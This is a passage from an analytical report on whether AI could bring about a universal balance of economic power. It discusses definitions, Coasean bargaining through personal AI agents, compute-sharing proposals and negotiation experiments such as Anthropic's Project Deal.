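# Is a universal balance of economic power a coherent goal for AI development?

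## What a balance of economic power would mean

Some people hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring about a universal balance of economic power, a distribution in which no person, firm or government, and no group of them that could realistically act together, can impose its terms on everyone else. Economic power here means the ability to use what one owns, earns, can offer or can withhold to get others to supply, do or accept things. Most adults have a little of it now because somebody needs their work, while a few own enough land, shares or machinery to set terms for thousands of others.

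If machines do nearly all the work in some country, then in the hopeful case a former bus driver there owns a share of them that the government cannot cancel, and receives an income from what they produce. She can turn down a bad offer from a landlord, a bank or a software company because somebody else will make her a better one. Her neighbours can do the same, and so can a farmer in a country with no AI industry. The founders of the big AI companies may still be much richer than she is, but they cannot force her to accept their terms.

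This picture is attractive but vague. It doesn't distinguish between money, property, choice and influence, and it is unclear who "everyone" includes. The name "economic singularity" adds to the confusion because it already has at least three other meanings.

### Four meanings of "economic singularity"

All of them borrow from the "technological singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and go on improving themselves, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects around 2045. The writer Calum Chace uses "economic singularity" for full automation, in which machines are better, faster and cheaper than people at every task a person might do for money. People would still raise children and grow tomatoes, but nobody would have a commercial reason to pay them for anything. *Two Singularities*, an early statement of the idea on Singularity Weblog, predicted that the economic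 singularity would come within about three decades, well before the technological one, and could be a very good thing if people prepare for it. Full automation, defined this way, doesn't specify who owns the machines.

The American political writer Steven Hill meant something much darker. He described it to Karlin, in *Runaway Capitalism Is Crushing American Workers*, as the tipping point at which a handful of powerful players have captured so much wealth that too few consumers can afford what businesses make. Workers are also customers, so when firms cut wages or jobs, sales fall, and the firms that lose those sales make further cuts. Hill was writing mainly about Uber and other platforms for casual work, with automation as one cause among several.

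Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explicitly took up Hill's term in November 2026 in *防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”* ("Preventing an AI 'economic singularity'"). Cai (2026) describes a sequence that starts with job losses, followed by worse distribution and economic disruption, and then by weaker growth from both the supply and demand sides. Cai sees no marked AI shock to Chinese employment so far. But Cai uses the gap between the new urban jobs China counts each year and the net increase in urban employment as a rough measure of jobs destroyed, and that gap has widened over the past decade or so.

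"The AI Layoff Trap", a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, formally models Hill's loop. As Business Standard's *An AI-driven efficient economy could also end up eliminating all demand* describes it, each firm gains by replacing staff with AI. When its competitors do the same, spending falls across the economy, and firms respond with more automation. The limiting case is boundless productivity with no demand. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that a basic income or worker shareholding would stop the process, and favour a tax on each job automated.

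*When AIs become consumers* argues that buyers need not be human. AI agents could earn money for completing tasks and spend it on energy, memory and processing power, replacing the customers that technology companies had lost. An economy could then escape Hill's crash and grow while most people lost any influence over it, so healthy demand is poor evidence of a balance.

Economists have usually used "economic singularity" to mean runaway growth. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether cheap computing could push growth rates up without limit. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers swap one input for another when their relative price changes. If the elasticity between information and everything else (labour, energy, materials) is above 1, producers can keep shifting towards information as it gets cheaper,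 and growth can keep accelerating. If it is below 1, the other inputs become the bottleneck and further gains in computing eventually stop mattering. Nordhaus's tests on American data, which predate the present generation of AI, suggested that the singularity was not near. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, asks whether demand for computation in the current boom is growing faster than its price is falling. Quiggin leans towards the view that AI will transform some fields and leave others alone, but concedes that no one can tell for sure. Even very rapid growth would not ensure a balance of economic power, since one family could still own the whole economy.

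In its hopeful sense, which concerns distribution directly, an economic singularity is the point at which AI would bring about a universal balance of economic power. The term has that meaning in the rest of this report. Full automation might lead to such a balance or to a very different outcome.

### The parts of economic power

Economic power has at least four parts. Income is what a person receives each month. Ownership covers assets that a person can use, sell, borrow against or leave to a child. Bargaining power is the ability to refuse an offer and still do tolerably well. The fourth part is being needed, which means that others lose something they care about if the person stops cooperating.

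People with equal incomes can still have very unequal ownership and bargaining power. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 3,000 a month. Ana's money is a grant from a government agency, which can reduce or stop it. Ben's comes from his own assets, worth 900,000 and yielding 4% a year. An income survey would show them as equal. But Ben can sell his assets and start a business, and he can sit out a dispute for years. If the agency attaches a condition to the grant, such as moving house or keeping quiet about the agency, Ana has to think hard about it.

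Neither of them is needed for any work they do. Chioma, a nurse, has the same 3,000 income and no savings. She is 900,000 poorer than Ben, but if she and her colleagues stay at home the hospital closes, and the people who run it know that. Being needed for their work has been most people's main source of economic power. A speaker quoted in *Extinction-level capitalism* says that democracy's balance of power assumes "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Cai (2026), in *theorising AI’s impact on China’s employment future*, describes how workers could lose this leverage in two phases. In the early phase, more skilled workers displace less skilled ones. In the later phase, machines tend to replace all human jobs, and differences in skill between people stop mattering.

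Bargaining power depends partly on the other three, since rich people can wait for a better offer and indispensable workers can strike. It deserves its own place because it can also change while the other three stay the same. If a second hospital opens across the road, Chioma's bargaining position improves even though her pay, savings and usefulness haven't changed.

Making everyone like Ben may not be enough. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives a historical reason to doubt that owning capital would protect people's power. The feudal aristocracy controlled the political system at the start of the Industrial Revolution, which needed huge investments in factories, railways and canals, yet it still lost relative power. This is only one precedent, and losing relative power is less severe than losing everything. But the value of property depends on whether other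 people will enforce the owner's title and on what the property can do under new conditions. Access to the technology may be worth even less. *A plausible AI economic scenario* describes a world where individuals everywhere have their own superhuman AI models but cannot compete with some 10 to 20 "superstar firms" in each major region, much as anyone can open an online shop today but most shoppers go to Amazon.

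### Balance, equality and who counts

A balance of economic power and equality of wealth can each exist without the other. Suppose every household in a village has property of the same market value, but one household's property includes the only well. In a dry summer that household can charge its neighbours whatever it likes, so power is out of balance despite the equal wealth. In the next village the richest family has five times the wealth of the median one, but there are six wells, several employers and a bank in the nearby town. The family can therefore outspend its neighbours but cannot command them, and power is, for practical purposes, balanced.

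The definition has to cover coalitions as well as individuals, which makes "no one can dominate" a stricter condition than it sounds. If three people each hold a third of the wealth, and wealth can buy force, any two of them can rob the third, so equality protects none of them. The definition should count only *feasible* coalitions, because a majority could nearly always overpower a minority if organising took no effort. Which coalitions are feasible depends on law, distance, trust and what each member risks by joining. Game theorists have used models called pillage games to study which divisions of wealth withstand such attacks.

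The meaning of a balance also depends on who the parties are. Power can be balanced among the citizens of one country while that country dictates terms to its neighbours, or among states that are each ruled by a dictator. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) instead considers four kinds of actor: People, the State, Enterprises and a subset of AI systems. It defines economic power as the ability to allocate or withhold resources, capital, labour and financial incentives, and calls for policy that prevents any one of the four from dominating.

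Their test for counting AI as an actor is functional, and they attribute no personhood to AI systems. A system counts as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A fraud-detection program that freezes bank accounts would qualify. In UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, the economist Anton Korinek makes a related comparison between people and machines, since both use scarce resources (food and electricity) to keep going and both contribute labour. He sees firms such as Google and Facebook as the most tangible agents of this kind so far.

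The four-actor scheme is useful as an inventory of each actor's economic levers. People have their labour, their spending as consumers and their ability to start businesses. Full automation takes away the labour, makes the spending depend on an income that someone else pays out, and leaves new businesses competing with firms that own better machines. But the scheme cannot define a *universal* balance, because "People" as a bloc could withstand the State and Enterprises while a few thousand individuals held nearly all of the bloc's power. In the hopeful picture, the freedom that matters is that of individual human beings in every country, and states, firms and AI systems are possible dominators. An AI system's power counts as its owner's if it acts on the owner's instructions, but a system that nobody can effectively control is a further party that the rest have to withstand.

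### Why a guaranteed minimum might not be enough

All this is demanding. Why not settle for making sure that nobody is poor?

One model of a balance of economic power is the property-owning democracy, which the American philosopher John Rawls contrasted with welfare-state capitalism in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). He took the term from the economist James Meade. A welfare state lets a small class own nearly all productive property and then supplements the incomes of those who end up with too little. A property-owning democracy spreads capital and education widely at the outset, so that fewer people need such support later. Rawls objected to the welfare state even if it guaranteed a generous minimum, because a small class that owns the economy will tend to run politics too, and people who live permanently on transfers may stop seeing themselves as equal members of society.

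Economists who write about AI divide along similar lines. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate, says in an interview in The Business Times' *虚实之间* that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is perhaps not a bad idea but only sets a floor. Under it, he says, most people would scrape by while a few took the enormous wealth that capital generates. He wants people to have a meaningful stake in the capital itself. Cai (2026), in *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, mostly recommends floors: moving from minimum wages towards living wages, paying all older people an unconditional pension, and widening income support with basic income as a reference point. Cai also wants regulation to steer AI towards assisting workers instead of replacing them. These proposals address income and the need for human workers, but not who owns the machines.

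The case for stopping at a floor is serious. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it matters morally whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally that some had more. The bus driver with a decent home, good medical care and time for her friends has no complaint just because a founder owns a moon base. A floor is also easier to define than a balance, and it doesn't require anyone to monitor coalitions or take property from people who have harmed no one.

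Ana has enough income this month, but whether she has enough in any sense worth caring about depends on whether the agency can stop paying her. A defender of sufficiency can accept this and define "enough" as an adequate income that nobody can take away. That is a good reply, and if such a guarantee existed, it would remove most of the practical case for a balance. But something has to prevent the income from being withdrawn. A constitution might, provided the people who control the economy cannot rewrite or ignore it, and whether they can depends on how power is distributed. The two sides then disagree less about morality than about whether legal promises are kept when the people who benefit from them have nothing to withhold.

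### What the usual statistics measure

Discussions of AI and distribution usually refer to the labour share, which is the part of national income paid for work, and the capital share, which is the rest and goes to the owners of capital. If a country produces 100 in a year and pays 60 in wages, its labour share is 60%. If automation then doubles output to 200 and wages rise to 80, workers earn a third more, but the labour share falls to 40%.

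According to World Journal's *AI愈強工作愈少？* ("The stronger the AI, the less work?"), Huang Yiping, an economist at Peking University, lists a falling labour share first among the ways AI could unbalance distribution. Huang fears a new "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen's name for the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, when output per head rose but ordinary wages did not. AI will not necessarily reduce the labour share. Li and Wang (2026), in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* ("How does progress in AI affect inequality?"), review research in which the creation of new tasks and AI's usefulness to workers also affect that share. In their reading, AI's effect on inequality depends on whether firms adopt it, which tasks it replaces, and the institutions around it.

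The labour share measures how income is divided between labour and capital, but it doesn't show who owns the capital. If every citizen owned an equal stake in the machines, a labour share of zero would be compatible with complete equality.

The Gini coefficient is about people. It runs from 0, where all have the same, to 1, where one holder has everything. To calculate it, take the average gap between all pairs of people, counting each person's zero gap with themselves, and divide by twice the mean:

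G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where n is the number of people, xᵢ is what person i has and x̄ is the mean. Let five people share 100, with 60 for one of them and 10 for each of the others. The mean is 20, the gaps add up to 400, and 400 divided by 2 × 25 × 20 gives 0.4. If one of the five had the whole 100 the result would be 0.8, and it approaches 1 as the population grows.

Ownership today is far from the hopeful picture. The richest tenth of Americans own about two-thirds of the country's net wealth and the bottom half about 2.5%, according to the article on Spence in The Business Times. The average person in the top tenth therefore owns roughly 130 times as much as the average person in the bottom half. These shares would imply a Gini coefficient of about 0.71 even if wealth were equal within the top tenth, within the bottom half and within the 40% in between. The true figure is higher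 because wealth within the top tenth is far from equal.

Gini coefficients measure inequality in wealth and income. The equal village with one well would have a Gini of 0, which means perfect equality. Bargaining power has only partial proxies, such as the number of competing employers in a town, and there is hardly any measure of how much a person is needed.

### The four tests

A proposal for a balance of economic power has to pass four tests. First, it must be possible to specify which people the goal covers, which parts of economic power it includes, which coalitions count as feasible, and what evidence would show whether the balance holds. "Everyone benefits from AI" fails this test because almost any outcome would satisfy somebody's reading of it.

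The goal must be consistent as well as precise. For example, a right to sell one's share of the machines is hard to reconcile with a promise that the shares will stay spread out. Similarly, an authority strong enough to stop anyone from dominating could itself become the dominant power.

The next question is whether the goal can be reached from a starting point where a tenth of Americans hold two-thirds of the country's wealth and are free to object. In *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform*, Zhou expects little from redistribution in China because owners of the technology are unlikely to share their gains voluntarily, and debt, pensions and healthcare already strain government budgets.

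The last test is whether the balance endures. People will immediately start to trade, save, gamble, inherit and form alliances, which can upset it. The essay "Capital in the 22nd Century" forecasts that ownership will concentrate once machines do the work. If keeping the balance requires redistribution every few years, someone must have the power to carry it out.

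## The proposal to give every person an AI agent that bargains for them

Repeated redistribution needs a strong central authority, but one hopeful proposal for advanced AI is meant to work with a much leaner one. Everyone would have an AI agent that searches, negotiates and makes deals for them, and people would settle most of their conflicts by bargaining through these agents instead of lobbying a government for rules. Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the fullest account of the idea. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He presents the proposal as an alternative to treating powerful AI like a weapon that only a central authority can hold.

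Krier cares more about freedom and coordination than about equality. But if a tenant's agent bargained as well as a property company's lawyers, that would change who can impose terms on whom, so his proposal is also about economic power.

### Coase's argument and the price of a quiet night

The British economist Ronald Coase set out the underlying argument in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960). When a factory's night work keeps its neighbours awake, the factory harms them without compensating them. Economists call this an externality, and the usual remedy is a tax or a ban. Coase pointed out that the two sides could also make a deal. If quiet is worth more to the neighbours than night work is to the factory, they can pay the factory to stop and both sides end up better off; otherwise, the night work continues.

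For this to work, somebody must clearly hold the right at the start, and transaction costs must be low. These are the costs of finding the people affected, agreeing on terms and making sure everyone keeps to them, and they are usually high.

Suppose the factory has the right to run at night, which is worth 500 a month to its owner, and 100 neighbours would each pay 8 a month for quiet. Quiet is worth 800 in total, so a deal would create a gain of 300. If organising it costs 10 per neighbour, the bill is 1,000 and nobody bothers. If software cuts the cost to 0.10 per neighbour, the bill is 10 and 290 of the gain is left. With c as the cost per neighbour, a deal is worth making when

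100 × 8 − 500 > 100c

which means when c is below 3.

If the neighbours were poorer, they would sleep just as badly, but none of them could spare more than 4 after rent and food. Together they could offer 400, and the owner wants at least 500, so the machines would keep running even if bargaining were free.

It also matters who holds the right. If the neighbours had a right to quiet, the owner would have to buy their consent and could offer at most 5 each. Neighbours who insisted on 8 would be able to sleep, but those behind on the rent might accept 4.50, in which case the factory would run and they would at least have the money. Krier accepts this. He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now, and he calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality".

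### What the agents would do

An agent would start by learning what its user wants, through conversations, adjustable settings and experience. It might learn that she tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, and that she will share a car to work if the detour takes less than ten minutes. There is some evidence that software can do this. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how AI agents may change markets, describes research in which crowd workers wrote a few sentences about the tasks they like. From these descriptions, a language model ranked a large set of tasks more accurately than people ranked a smaller one. Better models will misread their users less often, but may not help much when users don't know what they want.

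Next the agent has to find the other parties and negotiate. Suppose the user's son has asthma. Her agent broadcasts a high price for diesel trucks that want to use her street. A delivery firm's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour when it plans a route. The truck takes the detour if it is cheaper; otherwise the firm pays a fee to her and her neighbours. When a woman down the road goes into labour, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear a path to the hospital. The agents would enforce small deals like these themselves by holding the money in escrow until the other side has done what it promised and by keeping track of who cheats.

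Agents could also organise people. Today, a firm that wants to raise its emissions deals with thousands of scattered residents who will probably never meet. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming one collective price, like a "digital union". This part of his proposal bears most directly on a balance of power, because the difficulty of organising is a large part of why scattered people lose to a single company.

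Faster software doesn't remove the difficulty of bargaining in large groups, however. When a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each has a reason to hold out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the least she would accept. The software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the deal goes through, everyone receives the same price. He argues that exaggerating one's figure then gains nothing and risks losing the deal. That is true only if no homeowner's figure can affect the price. If everyone must get at least what she asked for, the highest figure sets the price, and whoever entered it gains by exaggerating. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that, under fairly general conditions, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead tends towards zero as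 the group grows, if only the members know their own valuations, each can refuse, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

Krier proposes two further safeguards. A coalition that blocks a project would have to compensate the people who lose by its veto, and anyone who names a high price for their consent would have to pay a percentage of it regularly. At 1% a year, a claim of 10 million would cost 100,000 annually. This fee would discourage bluffing, but it would also hit a pensioner who sincerely doesn't want to move, while a rich neighbour equally attached to the street could afford it.

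For some questions, Krier wants agents to switch from bidding to a democratic mode, in which each person has an equal vote regardless of wealth. But somebody has to decide which questions belong in which mode, and the answer isn't obvious. Krier lists neighbourhood character among the matters for equal votes, but also uses a dispute about an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood to show how pricing would work.

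### What stays with the state

Krier's proposal still needs a state. If the delivery firm agrees to the clean-air fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay. The state would keep property and contract law, criminal justice and constitutional rights, and it would prohibit acts that should not be allowed at any price, such as making a deadly pathogen. Democratic politics would decide who holds which rights before bargaining begins, with existing law as the baseline.

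The state still enforces every deal, and nothing outside the state can force it to keep its own promises. Krier discusses this problem, which the economist Daron Acemoglu has called the political Coase theorem. People with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later. Krier answers that open prices make theft and bribery more visible and that automated audits can catch corrupt officials. Both would help, but an audit only produces a report, and someone with the power to act on it must also be willing to. Krier also expects the state to become gradually automated, which would leave fewer clerks and police officers who could refuse an improper order.

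### Baseline agents and equal budgets

A market of agents could easily favour people who can afford better ones. Krier's main remedy is a baseline agent for everyone, which governments or charities would fund much as they fund public defenders. He also suggests vouchers, like those Sweden uses for schools, or an equal allowance of computing power for each person, with extra support for legal and democratic purposes. He expects the cost to fall towards zero, and points out that a billionaire's phone today is no more powerful than an ordinary person's.

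I doubt the comparison with phones would survive a negotiation.

A bargaining agent has to do well against another agent, whereas a phone only has to connect a call. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments in which more capable assistants tended to negotiate better deals for their users. Project Deal measured such effects directly in a market with stronger and weaker agents. Agents may also negotiate far more often than people do, so small advantages could add up. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent performs better with more computing power, people may spend heavily on it when the stakes are high. A corporate landlord could then run the same model as its tenant, but for a thousand times longer. If extra computing power stops helping beyond some modest point, a public baseline might be enough.

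Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest equalising budgets instead of agents. They build on a thought experiment by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which shipwrecked people receive equal numbers of clamshells and bid for everything on an island. In the AI version, each user would start with the same amount of a special currency. Their agents would spend it on shared resources such as computing power, private datasets and priority in a queue, but the agents themselves would not be auctioned.

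On this view, the auction's result is fair if it passes Dworkin's envy test, which requires that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose Ana, who lives on a government grant, and Ben, who lives on his assets, each start with 100 units. Ana's agent spends 70 on computing time, leaving her 30, and Ben's spends 60 on a medical dataset, leaving him 40. The auction passes the test if neither would want to swap their purchase and remaining units for the other's.

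Equal budgets would remove the influence of wealth from the factory dispute, though rather crudely. If the owner and the 100 neighbours each had 10 credits to spend on control of the night, the neighbours could together bid 1,000 against her 10, no matter how many people relied on the factory's products. Her customers would have to spend their own credits to back her. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that fair divisions can reduce total welfare, that more capable agents may still bid more cleverly, and that an auction ignores people who have no agent or don't want one.

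The connection to the ordinary economy is a harder problem. Tomašev and colleagues want some separation, partly because very fast agents could cause something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. But a completely separate currency would be useless to an agent that needs to book a real hotel room, so they consider letting people exchange it for ordinary money under supervision. Once Ben can buy credits with his investment income, he and Ana are no longer equal. To keep them equal, an authority that Ben and people like him couldn't control would have to restrict the exchange or keep issuing new credits.

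### Handing out computing power or the models themselves

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested giving people the computing power directly. In 2024 he wondered on a podcast whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power of GPT-7, a future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Business Insider quotes him as saying people would own "part of the productivity". TechSpot reports that he gave no further details, so it is unclear how big the shares would be or who would guarantee them.

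There is a serious economic argument for sharing out hardware. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy in which AI can do every essential task. Machines are scarce in the long run, but human thinking and software are not, because AI software can spread to all the hardware that can run it. The share of income going to physical capital, including computer hardware, therefore tends towards 100%, and equal stakes in that capital would mean roughly equal incomes. But Growiec and colleagues add that most of this equalising effect would disappear if people could transfer or accumulate the stakes.

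Altman's word "resell" could therefore mean selling this month's computing time or selling the right to all future slices. The first is like spending a month's wages, because the seller gets another slice next month. The second would let ownership concentrate again. A slice of one company's model is also a weaker asset than a share of the machines, because the company could change the terms and a slice of GPT-7 would lose much of its value when a better model came out.

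By 2026 Altman was talking about "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted in Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. Weeks objects that such private schemes would make people dependent on companies, and wants legislation and progressive taxes instead. In March 2026 Altman also described a future in which companies sell AI by the meter, like electricity (Windows Central, *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*), but customers who buy it this way own none of the productivity.

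Open-weight models would reduce dependence on any one provider. Their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and nobody can easily withdraw a copy already on someone's computer. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest models on sale. This gap hardly matters for checking a lease, but it could matter a lot when bargaining against a newer agent. Users still have to pay for the hardware, and open release gives the same capabilities to people who would use them for theft.

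### What agents may do to markets

In an earlier article from 1937, Coase used transaction costs to explain why firms exist. Buying every service on the market means searching, haggling and writing contracts, so it is often cheaper to employ people and tell them what to do. Shahidi and colleagues think that cheap agents could significantly change what firms do themselves and what they buy. One might hope for an economy of freelancers and small firms in which nobody is big enough to dictate terms.

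Agents could also make giant firms easier to run. Firms stop growing partly because coordinating more people gets harder. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) studies what happens when AI agents become good at coordinating with one another. In Imas's summary, AI beyond a certain threshold can let firms grow past this limit. Transaction costs fall both inside firms and between them, and which falls faster will affect whether power spreads out or concentrates.

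Much also depends on who runs the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which work for the user across many websites, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. The platform's agent is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer users towards whatever the platform wants to sell. Platforms could also slow down outside agents or block them. Krier expects competition to solve this, because users will abandon a disloyal agent when switching is easy. Yet he also wants the agent to spend years learning its user's values and habits, which will make switching hard unless the user can transfer that knowledge to a new agent.

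If everyone has an agent, some of the benefits cancel out. One applicant who can write 200 tailored job applications in an evening has an advantage. When all applicants do it, employers receive more applications than they can handle, and a careful cover letter no longer shows that the applicant is especially keen. Shahidi and colleagues report that many firms already receive several times more applications than in earlier years. They expect platforms to respond by charging for messages or limiting them, and the charges would be hardest on the people with the least money.

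Easier comparison won't necessarily bring prices down either. Sellers on the internet found ways to make their offers hard to compare, although many economists had expected it to wipe out price differences. Agents may even help sellers by revealing how much each customer would pay. If the factory owner's agent works out that every neighbour would pay 8 for quiet, it can hold out for 7.80. After bargaining costs of 0.10 each, the neighbours gain 10 between them and the owner gains 280, so the deal is efficient but nearly all the benefit goes to the owner. Shahidi and colleagues think that agents may learn to hide some information about their users to get better prices, and that regulation will probably also be necessary.

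### Which parts of economic power an agent can equalise

Agents mainly affect bargaining power. A family that buys a home once in ten years deals with professionals who do it every week. An agent that draws on millions of sales, and doesn't get tired or embarrassed, could close much of that gap. Shahidi and colleagues suggest agents may help most where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing phone contracts that don't match how they use their phones. These gains could be large, and they don't require confiscating anything.

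That makes the proposal easier to start than most. Krier expects people to let agents handle office thermostats and household chores first, and to trust them with bigger matters later. For the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, Obadia (2026) has already set out a research programme based on a similar vision of agents as people's faithful representatives.

But bargaining power also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Chioma, the nurse with no savings, has an agent that can find out what every hospital in the region pays and organise her colleagues in seconds. This should get her a better salary as long as hospitals need nurses. If machines take over nursing, she will have no labour to withhold. Ana's agent can help her by spotting an unlawful condition in her grant and appealing against it, but it can't give her another income if the appeal fails. Ben will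 probably get better terms than Ana even if their agents are identical, because he can afford to walk away.

Making it easier to organise also makes a balance harder to keep, because many more coalitions become feasible. The same agents that help ten thousand residents combine against a factory can help a city's landlords combine against their tenants just as quickly. Krier worries that minorities could hold majorities hostage and hopes that cleverly designed rules will prevent it. A majority could also find it easy to organise against a few people who own something worth taking.

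## Project Deal, a market with stronger and weaker agents

Whether agents will empower everyone depends partly on what happens when one side has a better agent than the other. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 Anthropic employees in a San Francisco office let copies of the company's AI model, Claude, buy and sell their belongings for them. In some versions of the market, about half of the employees had a weaker model without knowing it.

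### Four markets with the same people

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions. One man asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent adopted it. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging system, and nobody could step in. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Participants later received the $100 as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

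Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that people would hand over the goods. Participants didn't learn which one it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

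The real market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Anthropic compared the models in the two mixed markets, using prices from all four markets to help establish what each item usually sold for.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
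| Price received as a seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.2 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the choice of model made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value for the effect on an item's chance of selling is just above that threshold, and the one for satisfaction is far above it.

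The price effects are a few dollars each, but the median item cost only $12. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 when represented by Opus and for $38 when represented by Haiku. The average participant took part in five or six deals per market, so the weaker agent cost its user roughly $14 per market, plus the value of the missed deals.

### What random assignment can and cannot show

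Anthropic assigned models at random. If people had chosen their own, those with the best goods might have picked Opus, making it impossible to tell whether the model or the goods had raised prices. The same people and belongings also appeared in every market, so the researchers could compare results for the same person or item across markets. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

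Participants were assigned models at random, but the deals that took place were not random. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of its price advantage came from searching rather than bargaining. In the published averages, Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different goods. With the goods held constant, Haiku buyers paid an estimated $2.45 more than Opus buyers, less than half of that gap.

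The setting also limits how far the results generalize. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and some wanted their agents to be nice. They traded items such as ping-pong balls with the company's money, and all the agents came from one developer. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive, and companies bargaining for profit would probably push a weak agent harder.

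Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic suggests that people with worse agents might not realise they are losing out. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only 28 participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them ranked the Opus results higher while 11 ranked the Haiku results higher. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so some may well have noticed that Opus did better. However, they could see the results of all four markets side by side, while an ordinary buyer never sees the price that a better agent would have got.

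### Does the model matter more than the instructions?

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for that. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

*Agentic Interactions*, a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, suggests nearly the opposite. Each participant wrote one strategy for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and one for an agent selling it. If the talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Participants could rehearse as often as they liked and earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 their agents gained, averaged over both roles. Everyone therefore had the same goal, so differences in taste shouldn't have affected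 the outcome. A separate group negotiated over the same car in pairs, in real time and without agents.

People negotiating for themselves most often split the $4,000 evenly. The agents' results varied at least as much as theirs. *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a summary of a talk by Imas, reports that the identity of the person behind the agent accounts for 73% of the variation. The wording of the instructions accounts for 63%, and measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience for about 17%. The last two figures must overlap, since a person's traits affect the instructions they write. Switching to better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency" and see it as a possible new source of inequality.

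The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic compared people who asked for aggressive bargaining with people who didn't, whereas Imas and his co-authors let people write and test whole strategies. A good strategy may help even if telling an agent to be tough doesn't. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition that fits this reading. Entrants came from over 40 countries, and their agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents consistently outperformed cold ones. One agent told to win by ruthless tactics did badly because its counterparts kept walking away. The creator of the overall winning agent had told it to analyse its role, weigh each issue and set a walkaway point before negotiating.

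Anthropic, which ran Project Deal, also ran the closest thing to a replication, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices traded books through agents, and the company then reran every market dozens of times with other models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some people may therefore lose more by briefing their agent hastily than by using a weaker model.

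### Nine models selling houses and phones

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a wider range of models, without human participants. Nine models, paired with one another and with copies of themselves, negotiated the sale of 50 electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget varied from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale.

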